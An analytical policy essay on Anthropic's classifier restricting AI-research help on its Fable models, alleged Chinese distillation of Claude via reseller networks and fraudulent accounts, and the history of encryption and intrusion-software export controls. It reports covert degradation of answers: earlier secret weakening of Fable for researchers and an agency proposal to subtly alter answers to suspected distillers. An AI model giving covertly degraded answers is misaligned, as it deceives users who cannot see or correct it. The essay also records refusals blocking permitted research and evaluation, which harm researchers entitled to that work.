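Anthropic's most encouraging claim, made on its help pages in September, is that AI development is among the categories with its lowest false positive rates. In the API guide, however, it refers to low "volumes" of false positives, a different measure that can be low just because few people do the kind of work that triggers the classifier.

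Even a low false positive rate can be hard on the people it affects. Suppose 300 of a million requests really are frontier development, and a classifier catches all 300 but also flags one in 10,000 of the others, or about 100 requests. The false positive rate is only 0.01%, but about a quarter of the 400 flagged requests are mistakes. If all the mistakes are among 5,000 harmless requests sent by machine-learning researchers, those researchers have 2% of their harmless requests blocked.

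The rate also depends on what counts as a mistake. In its discussion of cybersecurity in the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic describes false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". Biology also has a low rate, yet Anthropic deliberately blocks a large fraction of the biology questions it considers dual-use (useful for both harmless and harmful purposes), and it advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable 5 or 5.1. By this definition, a harmless question that Anthropic blocks deliberately wouldn't count as a false positive, and a university's blocked code for distributed training may not count either.

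Individual complaints give only a rough idea of the problem. Noqta lists a researcher who triggered a safeguard by typing "Hello" and an immunologist whose use of the word "cancer" the system treated as a biosecurity risk. Both cases must have involved visible safeguards, because users could not have seen a hidden limit being triggered, although Noqta presents them as failures of the hidden limits. The cancer case clearly involved a biology safeguard.

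A better example comes from a reader's comment on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*. The reader reported being flagged for asking why an obscure 2012 paper on hierarchical reinforcement learning had received so little follow-up. That question is about the history of an academic idea and has little to do with building a frontier model. The reader didn't say which classifier flagged it, but it was most likely the one for AI development.

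Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August and announced substantially fewer false positives. The help page for Fable 5 and 5.1 lists no similar update to the AI development classifier, but it includes a request that users report wrongful blocks.

### What researchers have lost so far

Lambert found the visible restriction easier to accept. He can test Fable 5 in his own work and see whether the classifier interferes, and he wrote that the secret weakening had reduced his trust in Anthropic more than an open restriction would have. But he still objected to the restriction. He argued that science advances when independent people test and accept one another's ideas, which can't happen inside a few companies that keep the best tools for themselves. The argument is especially strong for safety, because outsiders need to be able to check what developers claim about their own models.

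Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that other critics worried the restrictions, and especially the secrecy, would hinder university research. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on GPU inference, which means running finished models rather than training them. The Next Web reported this complaint on 12 June, just after the hidden limits ended, so SemiAnalysis may have been describing those limits rather than the visible classifier.

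The best-documented harm is to independent evaluators. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the fallback rate was 100%. These problems involved all of Fable 5's classifiers, and the cybersecurity classifier seems more likely than the AI development one to have caused the fallbacks on a general programming test.

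Refusals and fallbacks leave an evaluator with no good way to score a model. Suppose the classifiers flag 10% of the questions in a test, and that Fable 5 would get 80% of all questions right and Opus 4.8 would get 60%. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, Fable 5 scores 72%. If Opus answers the flagged questions, the combined score is 78%, which measures neither model alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute has adapted its evaluation software so that testers can name a fallback model in advance. The software also records the category that caused a refusal when a request ends in one. These changes help testers see where the classifiers affected a test, but not how Fable 5 would have answered. Evaluators who work with Anthropic, such as METR, can test the model without these safeguards, but others depend on the public version.

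Evidence that the restriction has pushed researchers towards open models is weaker. Lambert wrote that the week's events had strengthened his wish to keep open AI science alive, and cited Olmo, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI publishes with their training data and code. He also noted that building shared research infrastructure is different from having to fight for access to research tools. American companies are increasingly using DeepSeek's models, but The Next Web attributes this to price.

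Anthropic's reply, as its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez, is that the safeguards "do not affect the vast majority of coding and ML work". That is probably true, because most academic work on AI involves tasks such as testing existing models, building datasets and adapting models to new uses, and little of it requires a new chip or a large training run. Researchers whom the classifier stops can use Opus 5, which is a good model.

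The reply is weaker for people who build open models, because they do the work that Anthropic lists. There aren't many of them, but many other researchers use what they produce. An interpretability group that studies Olmo may never send Claude a request that the classifier would flag, but it could still be harmed if the next Olmo is late or worse. No such harm has been documented so far, and the availability of Opus 5 makes a long delay unlikely.

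### Would vetted access work?

Lambert proposes giving academics and people at nonprofits, himself included, access without the safeguards. He argues that if Anthropic wants to control who builds frontier AI, it can check who its customers are, as banks do.

Anthropic already does this in two other fields. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets organisations doing legitimate biological research use its most capable models for their own research and development. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes the safeguards for people who defend computer systems. Anthropic's pages on Fable 5.2 and the Opus models direct researchers in both fields to these programmes but list no equivalent for AI researchers. The company also considers "account trust signals" when it refines the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5, but it doesn't explain what they are or whether they affect this category.

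Vetting is harder to design for AI research than for biology. When Anthropic checks a biology laboratory, it wants to know whether the people there might make a weapon, so an honest drug company should pass. But Anthropic may not want to help an AI company even if it is honest. Academics may not want to compete, but they publish, so any gain in training efficiency that Claude helps them find becomes available to Anthropic's rivals. If taken seriously, this concern would be a reason to exclude the builders of open models, whom Lambert most wants to let in.

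That objection has less force for small projects. A group that uses a few hundred chips to study how models learn to deceive is unlikely to teach a frontier developer much about running 50,000 chips. Anthropic could admit such groups if they described their project and stated how much computing power they would use, and if a university or nonprofit vouched for the details. It would still have to trust what applicants told it, as it presumably does to some extent in biology. Independent researchers would find it harder to qualify because they have no institution to vouch for them.

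## Contract bans, country bans and the copying of models by distillation

Before Anthropic built its classifier, developers tried to stop rivals from using their models with contract terms and by refusing customers from certain countries. In 2026, Anthropic and the US government between them accused eight Chinese companies of getting around these bans, mainly to train their own models on the restricted models' answers.

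### What the contracts forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 forbids customers to use a model's output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) also ban developing competing models and extracting a model's parameters. Google later widened the ban on extraction to cover reverse engineering.

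Anthropic's clause is the broadest, because it covers products as well as models. Taken literally, it would stop a company from asking Claude to write the billing software for a rival chatbot. OpenAI's clause restricts what customers do with the output, so it covers training code as well as answers used as training data. OpenAI's older *Business Terms* listed two exceptions. Customers could train models that sort or classify data, as long as they kept those models to themselves, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models.

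Anthropic doesn't define "competing". A university that gives away a small language model might be competing with Anthropic's cheapest product, and a cautious legal department would probably tell the researchers not to risk it, while a start-up that didn't care about the clause would go ahead without asking. Anthropic can't easily tell whether a customer is building a competitor, since the same training script could produce a fraud detector or a rival to Claude. The clause therefore mainly restricts companies that want to comply, or that have investors and a reputation to protect.

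If Anthropic reasonably believes that a customer has broken the clause, it can suspend the account. Ending the contract for a breach requires 30 days' notice, during which the customer can fix the breach. A claim for money starts with 45 days of informal talks and then goes to an arbitrator in San Francisco or Dublin, though Anthropic can also seek a court order to stop the conduct.

The money at stake may be small. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A rival that spent $2 million on Claude and saved $50 million in research costs would owe at most $2 million, unless the arbitrator set the limit aside, perhaps because of fraud. OpenAI's agreement is tougher because it allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions and lifts the cap on damages for wilful misconduct. But before claiming damages,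 either company would have to find out who the customer really was.

Both companies also give customers ownership of the answers. A developer that objects to distillation may therefore have to argue that the customer broke the contract, since it can't easily argue that the customer took its property. The contract argument is weaker against a company that bought the answers from someone else and never signed.

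### Bans by country and ownership

In June 2024, OpenAI told developers in China that it would block their access to its API from 9 July. It had never officially offered the API there, but many developers had been using it. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by refusing service to any company more than half owned by owners from an unsupported country, such as China, wherever the company operates. longform.social's *Anthropic alleges large-scale distillation campaigns targeting Claude* (2026) reports that this also denies commercial access to the foreign subsidiaries of the Chinese developers accused of distillation.

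A developer can estimate a user's location from the network address, phone number and payment card, but these reveal little about who owns the customer. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can have a Singapore address, phone number and bank card, so the developer has to check company records and perhaps trace the owners of the owners. Anthropic's terms require customers to help verify their identity. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company's systems can demand proof of identity when they detect signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

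Resellers weaken both contract bans and country bans. These services, known in China as "transfer stations", hold many accounts, often under false identities, and pass their customers' requests on to an American model. Anthropic sees the reseller's accounts and has to work out who is behind them. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic found one network that ran tens of thousands of accounts at once across several cloud providers.

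Closing accounts one at a time achieves little against such a network. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic also alleges that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The reseller offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax.

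Buyers of resold access don't always get the model they pay for. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that a resold model labelled "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a set of medical questions in a test by CISPA, a German security research centre. The real model scored almost 84% through Google's own service. So the bans do disadvantage people who buy access this way. A large AI company can check the quality of what it buys, but a student in Shanghai who wants help with an experiment may not notice the substitution.

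### How distillation works

To distil a model (the teacher), a company sends it many requests and trains another model (the student) on the answers. Developers legitimately distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

The most useful records are often long. In a coding session, the teacher may read files, run a test and try something else when it fails, and the student can learn from each step. Companies also want the teacher's chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers. For a hard mathematics problem, the working could run to thousands of words even if the answer is a single number.

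In supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token at a time. For a request *x* and an answer made up of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to reduce

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁; θ)

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a probability of 10%, it adds about 2.3 to the total. At 90% it adds only about 0.1. After enough examples, the student tends to go about a task much as the teacher would.

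The teacher can also judge the student's work. The student attempts a task several times, the teacher scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. Anthropic reports that Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) and Xiaomi both used Claude to judge answers and to clean up training data.

Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation produced large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It also found that a distilled model could become more capable in biology or cybersecurity even if the exchanges had little to do with either. Anthropic gives no figures for these experiments, but the second result is plausible, because a model that reasons better will do better at most things.

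The teacher's safeguards mostly don't carry over to the student. Classifiers run outside the teacher model, so training on its answers doesn't copy them. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests by seeing the teacher refuse them, but a company that wants useful training data has good reason to discard the refusals. The student's owner also doesn't get the teacher's parameters or the methods used to train the teacher, and still needs a good base model and the chips to train it.

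### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026) reported that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5.

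On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy, and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

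The advisory is unusually specific, but some of its details don't fit together. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and kept updating V3 for the rest of the year. Those updates may explain why the later models are on the list, but they don't explain the dates the agencies gave. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence that lets others build on it.

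Two days later, Anthropic published its own report, which named seven companies. It left out StepFun and added Xiaomi and SenseTime.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Trained Qwen models on Claude's reasoning; used Claude for AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed users' requests to Claude and trained on some of the answers |
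| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Passed some users' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracted and cleaned up Claude's reasoning; used Claude to judge answers |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No period given | No figure given | Bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude |
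| MiniMax | No period given | No figure given | Ran a reseller through a shell company |

The periods differ too much to rank the campaigns directly. If Alibaba's campaign lasted all three months, it averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, and DeepSeek averaged about half that in July. The five figures add up to roughly 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. Anthropic may have become better at finding such campaigns, but its earlier bans hadn't stopped them.

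Anthropic alleges that Moonshot sometimes gave users of its Kimi model answers from Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly sent Claude almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. Moonshot would have gained realistic training data as well as good answers for its customers, who would not have known that Anthropic was receiving their data. Anthropic says the requests included an engineer's working passwords for several Chinese companies and surveillance footage from someone it believes was connected to the Chinese army.

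Anthropic could see the requests that reached its servers, but not directly what appeared on the customers' screens or what went into Moonshot's training runs. It doesn't explain how it established either. It expresses high confidence in its attributions, but outsiders can't check them.

The report also gives only limited support to the advisory's claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. Anthropic wrote that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or Mythos-class models. The Fable attempt that Anthropic describes in detail was by Zhipu.

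### The replies from China

China's government rejected the accusations. The Chinese embassy called them "pure slander" when the White House made them in April, according to PC Gamer. The day after the advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning urged the United States to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

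Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the ministry had not addressed any of the claims about particular companies, and that the companies apparently hadn't either. Moonshot had already denied distillation in July, according to TIMEWELL, a Japanese consultancy. But Moonshot's denial and Mao's statement both came before Anthropic published its claim about Kimi's users, so neither was a response to it. Silence also isn't much evidence of guilt, because lawyers may have told a company facing possible sanctions or lawsuits to say nothing.

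In June, after Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute. Tian called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the technique is widely used, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies dispute that. They object to the false accounts and the lack of permission, which his argument doesn't address.

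American developers have also taken other people's work without asking. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that they face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations over their training data, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one brought by authors. This weakens the moral complaint about distillation, but it doesn't affect whether the distillation happened.

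Chinese companies very probably did use distillation on a large scale. Anthropic and the agencies describe similar methods and name five of the same companies, although they may have shared information, so their accounts are not fully independent. The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can collect many answers from another company's model and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the published figures don't measure how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector as a whole.

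### Ordinary answers are enough

Some of the alleged use directly assisted AI R&D. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude to build infrastructure for model development and to study model architectures, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. A classifier like Fable 5's might have stopped some of this work if Anthropic had applied it to the Opus models that these companies were mostly using.

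Restricting help with AI research would have done little about distillation. Suppose Claude receives a Kimi user's request for help with a bug in an online shop. A classifier for AI research has no reason to flag the request, but Claude's answer still shows a student model how to find a bug. After training on enough such answers, the student may be good enough to help its owner write training code. Alibaba also collected examples of kernel development, which would teach that skill more directly. The student's owner then has its own assistant that will answer the questions Claude refuses.

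Restricting a subject can protect a model when a rival wants that subject in particular, but the rival may then collect similar data from other models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity and gave up because the safeguards made them much less useful. Zhipu's employees then switched to collecting similar data from Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model, because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

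To catch distillation, a developer has to look at who is asking as well as what they ask, because a single account can look innocent. The 300,000 requests that Moonshot allegedly passed on come to fewer than six per account per day, about what an ordinary user might send. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, each account averaged around 850, which is a lot for one person but not for a company running an automated service. The evidence comes from what the accounts have in common, such as payment details, timing or similar requests.

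Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation and ban them together. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, because the accused companies spread their requests over several providers, so each sees only part of the pattern.

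The agencies' other recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This resembles the hidden weakening that Anthropic had dropped in June after researchers objected. Targeting suspicious accounts is easier to defend than targeting a field of research, but an honest customer wrongly suspected of distilling would still get bad answers without knowing why. It might not work for long either, since the agencies report that the companies test the answers for such countermeasures.

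Other defences make the model less useful to everyone. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the records less valuable for training. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose the reasoning. Both are sensible precautions, but they leave outside researchers with less material for studying how models reason.

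None of this helps much with SenseTime's alleged method. The records it bought came from people who had used Claude through other companies' apps and services, which logged the conversations and sold them. Each of those people may have had an ordinary reason for asking, so Anthropic had no extraction campaign to detect when the requests came in.

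## Export controls on encryption software and hacking tools

A government can imprison people who violate export controls, whereas an AI developer that catches a customer breaking its terms can close the account and perhaps sue. In the 1990s the United States used the threat of prison to try to keep strong encryption software inside the country. In 2013 it agreed with 40 other governments to control exports of tools for breaking into computers. Officials loosened both sets of controls after long arguments with the people who write such software.

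### How export rules reached source code and classrooms

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the government put encryption software on the Munitions List, which otherwise consists mostly of weapons. Exporting it without a licence was a felony. Licences were hard to get for encryption the government couldn't easily break, according to *Author's preface to the book* (Zimmermann, 1995).

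In December 1996 President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which regulates dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). But Commerce still treated encryption more strictly than other software. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court explained that other software could be exempt from licensing if it was already public, came from fundamental research or was available from foreign sources, but encryption software got none of these exceptions.

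"Export" also had a broad meaning. Under the deemed export rule, describing a program aloud to a foreign student in the United States counted as an export. Posting an encryption program on a website counted too, unless the author took steps to keep foreigners out.

Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio, worried that he might have to turn away foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley 209 F.3d 481 (6th Cir. 2000)*. In 1997 he asked the Commerce Department about his teaching materials. Officials told him he could export the printed first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, but that an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software.

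### The investigation of PGP

In June 1991, Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. The Senate was considering a resolution that companies should give the government a way to read encrypted messages, and he wanted people to have the program before any ban. A friend posted it to an online discussion group and marked it "US only" at his request, according to *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (Zimmermann, 2001). But there was no way to enforce the label online, and PGP soon spread abroad. Volunteers improved it, and the second version came out in ten foreign languages in September 1992.

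Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993. He faced up to 51 months in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*. In January 1996 they dropped the case without giving a reason. One of the prosecutors, William Keane, warned against "concluding the Internet is now free for export", according to McCullagh's (1996) mailing list post *Re*. The government had not lost in court, and programmers still didn't know whether posting code online was a crime.

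By then PGP had become the most widely used program for encrypting email. Zimmermann thought the investigation had helped it spread by giving it publicity and a "forbidden" appeal. He was not a neutral observer, but the investigation had not stopped the program from spreading.

Zimmermann had also found that the rules were weaker for code printed in a book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, in a font that a scanner could read. The publisher asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt from export controls, but had received no answer when he gave the *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* in 1996 to support a lawsuit against the rules. The government had already allowed the export of another book of encryption code, but refused a request to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk because it classed the disk as a weapon.

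Activists later used this distinction to export a new version of PGP. They took its source code to Norway in 12 printed volumes, totaling 6,000 pages, and scanned it. About 80 volunteers proofread the result, according to Antonomasia's *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997), and it went up on a University of Oslo website that August. But The Irish Times had already reported, in *Publish and be scanned*, that another copy was on a Dutch server, presumably after an illegal export. So the scanning project mattered only to people who wanted a legal copy, since anyone else could already get the program.

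### What the courts decided about code as speech

Daniel Bernstein brought the lawsuit that Zimmermann supported. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had noticed that the rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that nobody can practically turn back. He wrote a program called Snuffle, with fewer than four printed pages of source code, to show how easily one could build encryption out of such a function. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the program, his instructions in English and his academic paper. After he sued in 1995, it dropped the requirement for the paper.

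On 6 May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence before publication was therefore a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. The First Amendment rarely allows such restraints.

The judges objected to how much freedom officials had. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They were supposed to decide within 90 days, but they could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

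In its narrow ruling, the majority said it was not holding that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs directly. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought encryption source code was closer to a tool than to an article about cryptography, because people mostly exchange it for what it does, although Bernstein might still have had a claim about his own academic use.

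Bernstein's victory lasted until 30 September 1999, when the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The opinion is therefore not binding precedent. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. According to *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003), a government lawyer assured the court that officials didn't want researchers at conferences emailing them about every change to an algorithm. The judge relied on such assurances and dismissed the case without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. Bernstein could return to court if the government threatened to enforce them against him.

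Junger's case produced the more durable ruling. He had lost in the trial court, which thought that the function of encryption code outweighed its expressive side. On 4 April 2000, the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The judges did not strike down the export rules. They wrote that national security can outweigh the interest in free speech, but that the government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rules would reduce them. They left the trial court to apply this standard to the newly loosened rules.

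So neither case settled how far a government may go in licensing the publication of code. Courts can still avoid the question, as the Second Circuit (2020) did when it dismissed a similar challenge to arms-export licensing because the speaker was no longer at risk of injury.

The First Amendment limits only governments, so it gives a customer no right to an answer from Claude, and Anthropic can refuse to discuss distributed training for almost any reason. It could be relevant to a government order such as the one on Fable 5, but both cases were about professors who wanted to publish code they had written themselves. Neither court had to decide whether a model's answers are speech, or whose speech they would be.

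### Weakened versions for foreigners

American companies could sell encryption abroad more easily if they made it weak. For the ciphers that scramble the data itself, this meant a 40-bit key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. A machine that tests a billion keys a second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key, more than two years for 56-bit keys, and about 10²² years for 128-bit keys.

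Web encryption also uses RSA, a method for sending keys safely. An RSA key contains a large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can find those primes can decrypt the messages. Export rules limited this number to 512 bits, or about 155 digits. Researchers first factored an RSA key of this size in 1999, according to *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017).

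In January 2000 the government created an exception that let authors post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified officials. The government also let companies sell strong encryption products in most of the world after a technical review. Zimmermann described this as the collapse of the controls. According to Muffett in *The PGPi scanning project*, the security writer Ian Grigg thought it was "a tactical withdrawal" from ground the government couldn't hold. The timing gives Grigg's view some support, because the exception also spared the government a ruling from the larger panel in Bernstein's case.

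### FREAK and the return of the export keys

Fifteen years later, the weak keys turned out to endanger Americans. Netscape had designed SSL, the original system for encrypting web traffic, to let a browser and a server agree on a method both supported. American servers offered strong encryption to American browsers and export encryption to everyone else. After 2000 there was little reason to keep the weak option, but many servers still had it.

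In 2015 Beurdouche and colleagues found that many browsers would accept a weak RSA key even when they had asked for a strong one. They called the resulting attack FREAK. Someone who controlled a café's wireless network, for example, could use it against a customer who was logging in to a bank:

1. The customer's browser asks the bank's server for strong encryption.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and changes it to ask for export encryption.
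3. The server replies with a 512-bit key, which the browser wrongly accepts.
4. The attacker factors the key and can then read or alter everything the customer and the bank send each other.

By then, factoring such a key took about seven and a half hours and $104 of rented computing, according to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015). That was too slow to do while a customer waited, but many servers used the same weak key until they restarted, so the attacker could factor it in advance and use it for days.

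Cryptography Engineering reported that 36.7% of 14 million secure websites still supported the obsolete export keys, while Beurdouche and colleagues put the share at more than 25%. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the tax authority and the National Security Agency (NSA), which had wanted weak encryption. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, described a second attack, Logjam, that used export-grade versions of a different method for agreeing on keys.

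FREAK also depended on a programming error, but without the export rules there would have been no weak key for browsers to accept. The government had assumed that Americans would use strong encryption and foreigners would use weak encryption, which was hard to guarantee when the same software contained both.

The altered answers that the NSA and two other US agencies recommended giving to suspected distillers could spread in a similar way. If a Chinese company trained an open-weight model on flawed answers about network security, American companies that used the model might copy the flaws into their own systems, with no reason to suspect that an American developer had introduced them. A visible fallback, such as the one from Fable 5 to an Opus model, carries much less of this risk because Opus's answers are not deliberately flawed.

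### Did the controls delay anyone?

There is plenty of evidence that determined foreigners got strong encryption anyway. PGP reached other countries within months, or at most a few years, of its release. Cryptography Engineering notes that foreigners could get around the checks on who was downloading strong versions of Netscape's browser, or write the encryption themselves. American companies could also move the work abroad. C2Net built a team of programmers offshore, and RSA Security hired foreign developers because importing strong encryption was easier than exporting it. In those cases the controls probably helped build the foreign expertise they were supposed to limit.

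Unlike C2Net, most American companies sold weakened products overseas, according to a founder's account on the weblog Financial Cryptography (2008). Most people use the software they are given without checking its key length, so the controls probably kept much ordinary foreign web traffic easy to read until about 2000. That could have been very useful to an agency that intercepted messages in bulk.

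The government told the Ninth Circuit that it was worried about foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers. They also had the best reasons to look for stronger encryption than the controls allowed. Some of them must have been careless, so the controls may have helped to catch a few, but they probably delayed these groups less than other users.

The encryption controls are a discouraging precedent for restricting AI R&D assistance. Weak default encryption can be valuable to an intelligence agency even if a few people avoid it, but restrictions on frontier AI research are aimed at a few companies with money, skilled engineers and a strong incentive to find another route. If the restrictions slowed thousands of students and small firms instead, that would be a harm caused by the policy rather than a partial success.

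The NSA may also have wanted to slow the spread of skills. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), Zimmermann recalled Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, telling him that the agency had been particularly worried that PGP's source code would teach people how to write strong encryption. This account is second-hand and came many years later, but the worry makes sense. AI developers have much the same worry about distillation.

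### Publishing a program and hosting a model

Bernstein made Snuffle, which the government controlled, by adding a few pages of code to a component that it didn't control. Classifier designers face a similar problem, because a company building a frontier model could assemble its training software from ordinary pieces that there is no reason to flag.

The biggest difference is that nobody could recall PGP once a copy was on a foreign computer. Its owner could keep running it and pass it on to anyone, whatever American officials decided later. Anthropic can cut off a customer's access to Claude at any time, so a restriction on a hosted model is much easier to enforce than a ban on exporting a program, even if resellers weaken it.

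Anyone with a home computer could run the encryption program PGP, and messages it had encrypted well stayed hard to read after better programs came out. AI developers are in a race, so help from last year's model is worth less when a competitor has this year's. They also need huge numbers of chips to use what they learn. Delaying access by a few months could therefore matter in AI, though it would have mattered little in encryption.

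Open-weight models are much closer to PGP, and export rules would probably work about as well against them as they did against Zimmermann's program.

### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use items to control, then write the lists into their own export laws. The United States and most European countries belong to it, but China and Israel do not. In December 2013 the members added an entry aimed at spyware. Researchers had found products from companies such as Gamma International and Hacking Team in the hands of governments that spied on activists and journalists.

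The new entry defined "intrusion software" by what it does. The software had to be designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or alter how a program normally runs so that the program would carry out instructions from outside.

The members controlled the systems and software used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software. They did not control intrusion software itself, so the owner of an infected laptop didn't need a licence to take it abroad. They also controlled "technology" for developing intrusion software. In export law, technology means the specific information needed to develop, make or use something, and it can include training and advice.

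The wording on technology caused most of the problems. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a South Korean phone. The manufacturer may not believe the flaw is serious without an exploit, so the researcher writes one, a short program that uses the flaw to get past the phone's protections and make it run outside instructions. That makes the exploit intrusion software. An explanation of how it works could then be technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing that explanation to the manufacturer would be an export.

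Wassenaar controls generally exempt information in the public domain. The researcher could therefore have published the details for everyone, including criminals, without a licence, but might have needed one to warn the manufacturer privately, even though governments should have preferred the private warning.

### The American draft and the response

European Union countries began to apply the entry around the start of 2015. The US Commerce Department published a draft of its own version on 20 May 2015. The draft would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Commerce also planned to refuse most applications for products that included zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker. It stated that the draft covered proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them.

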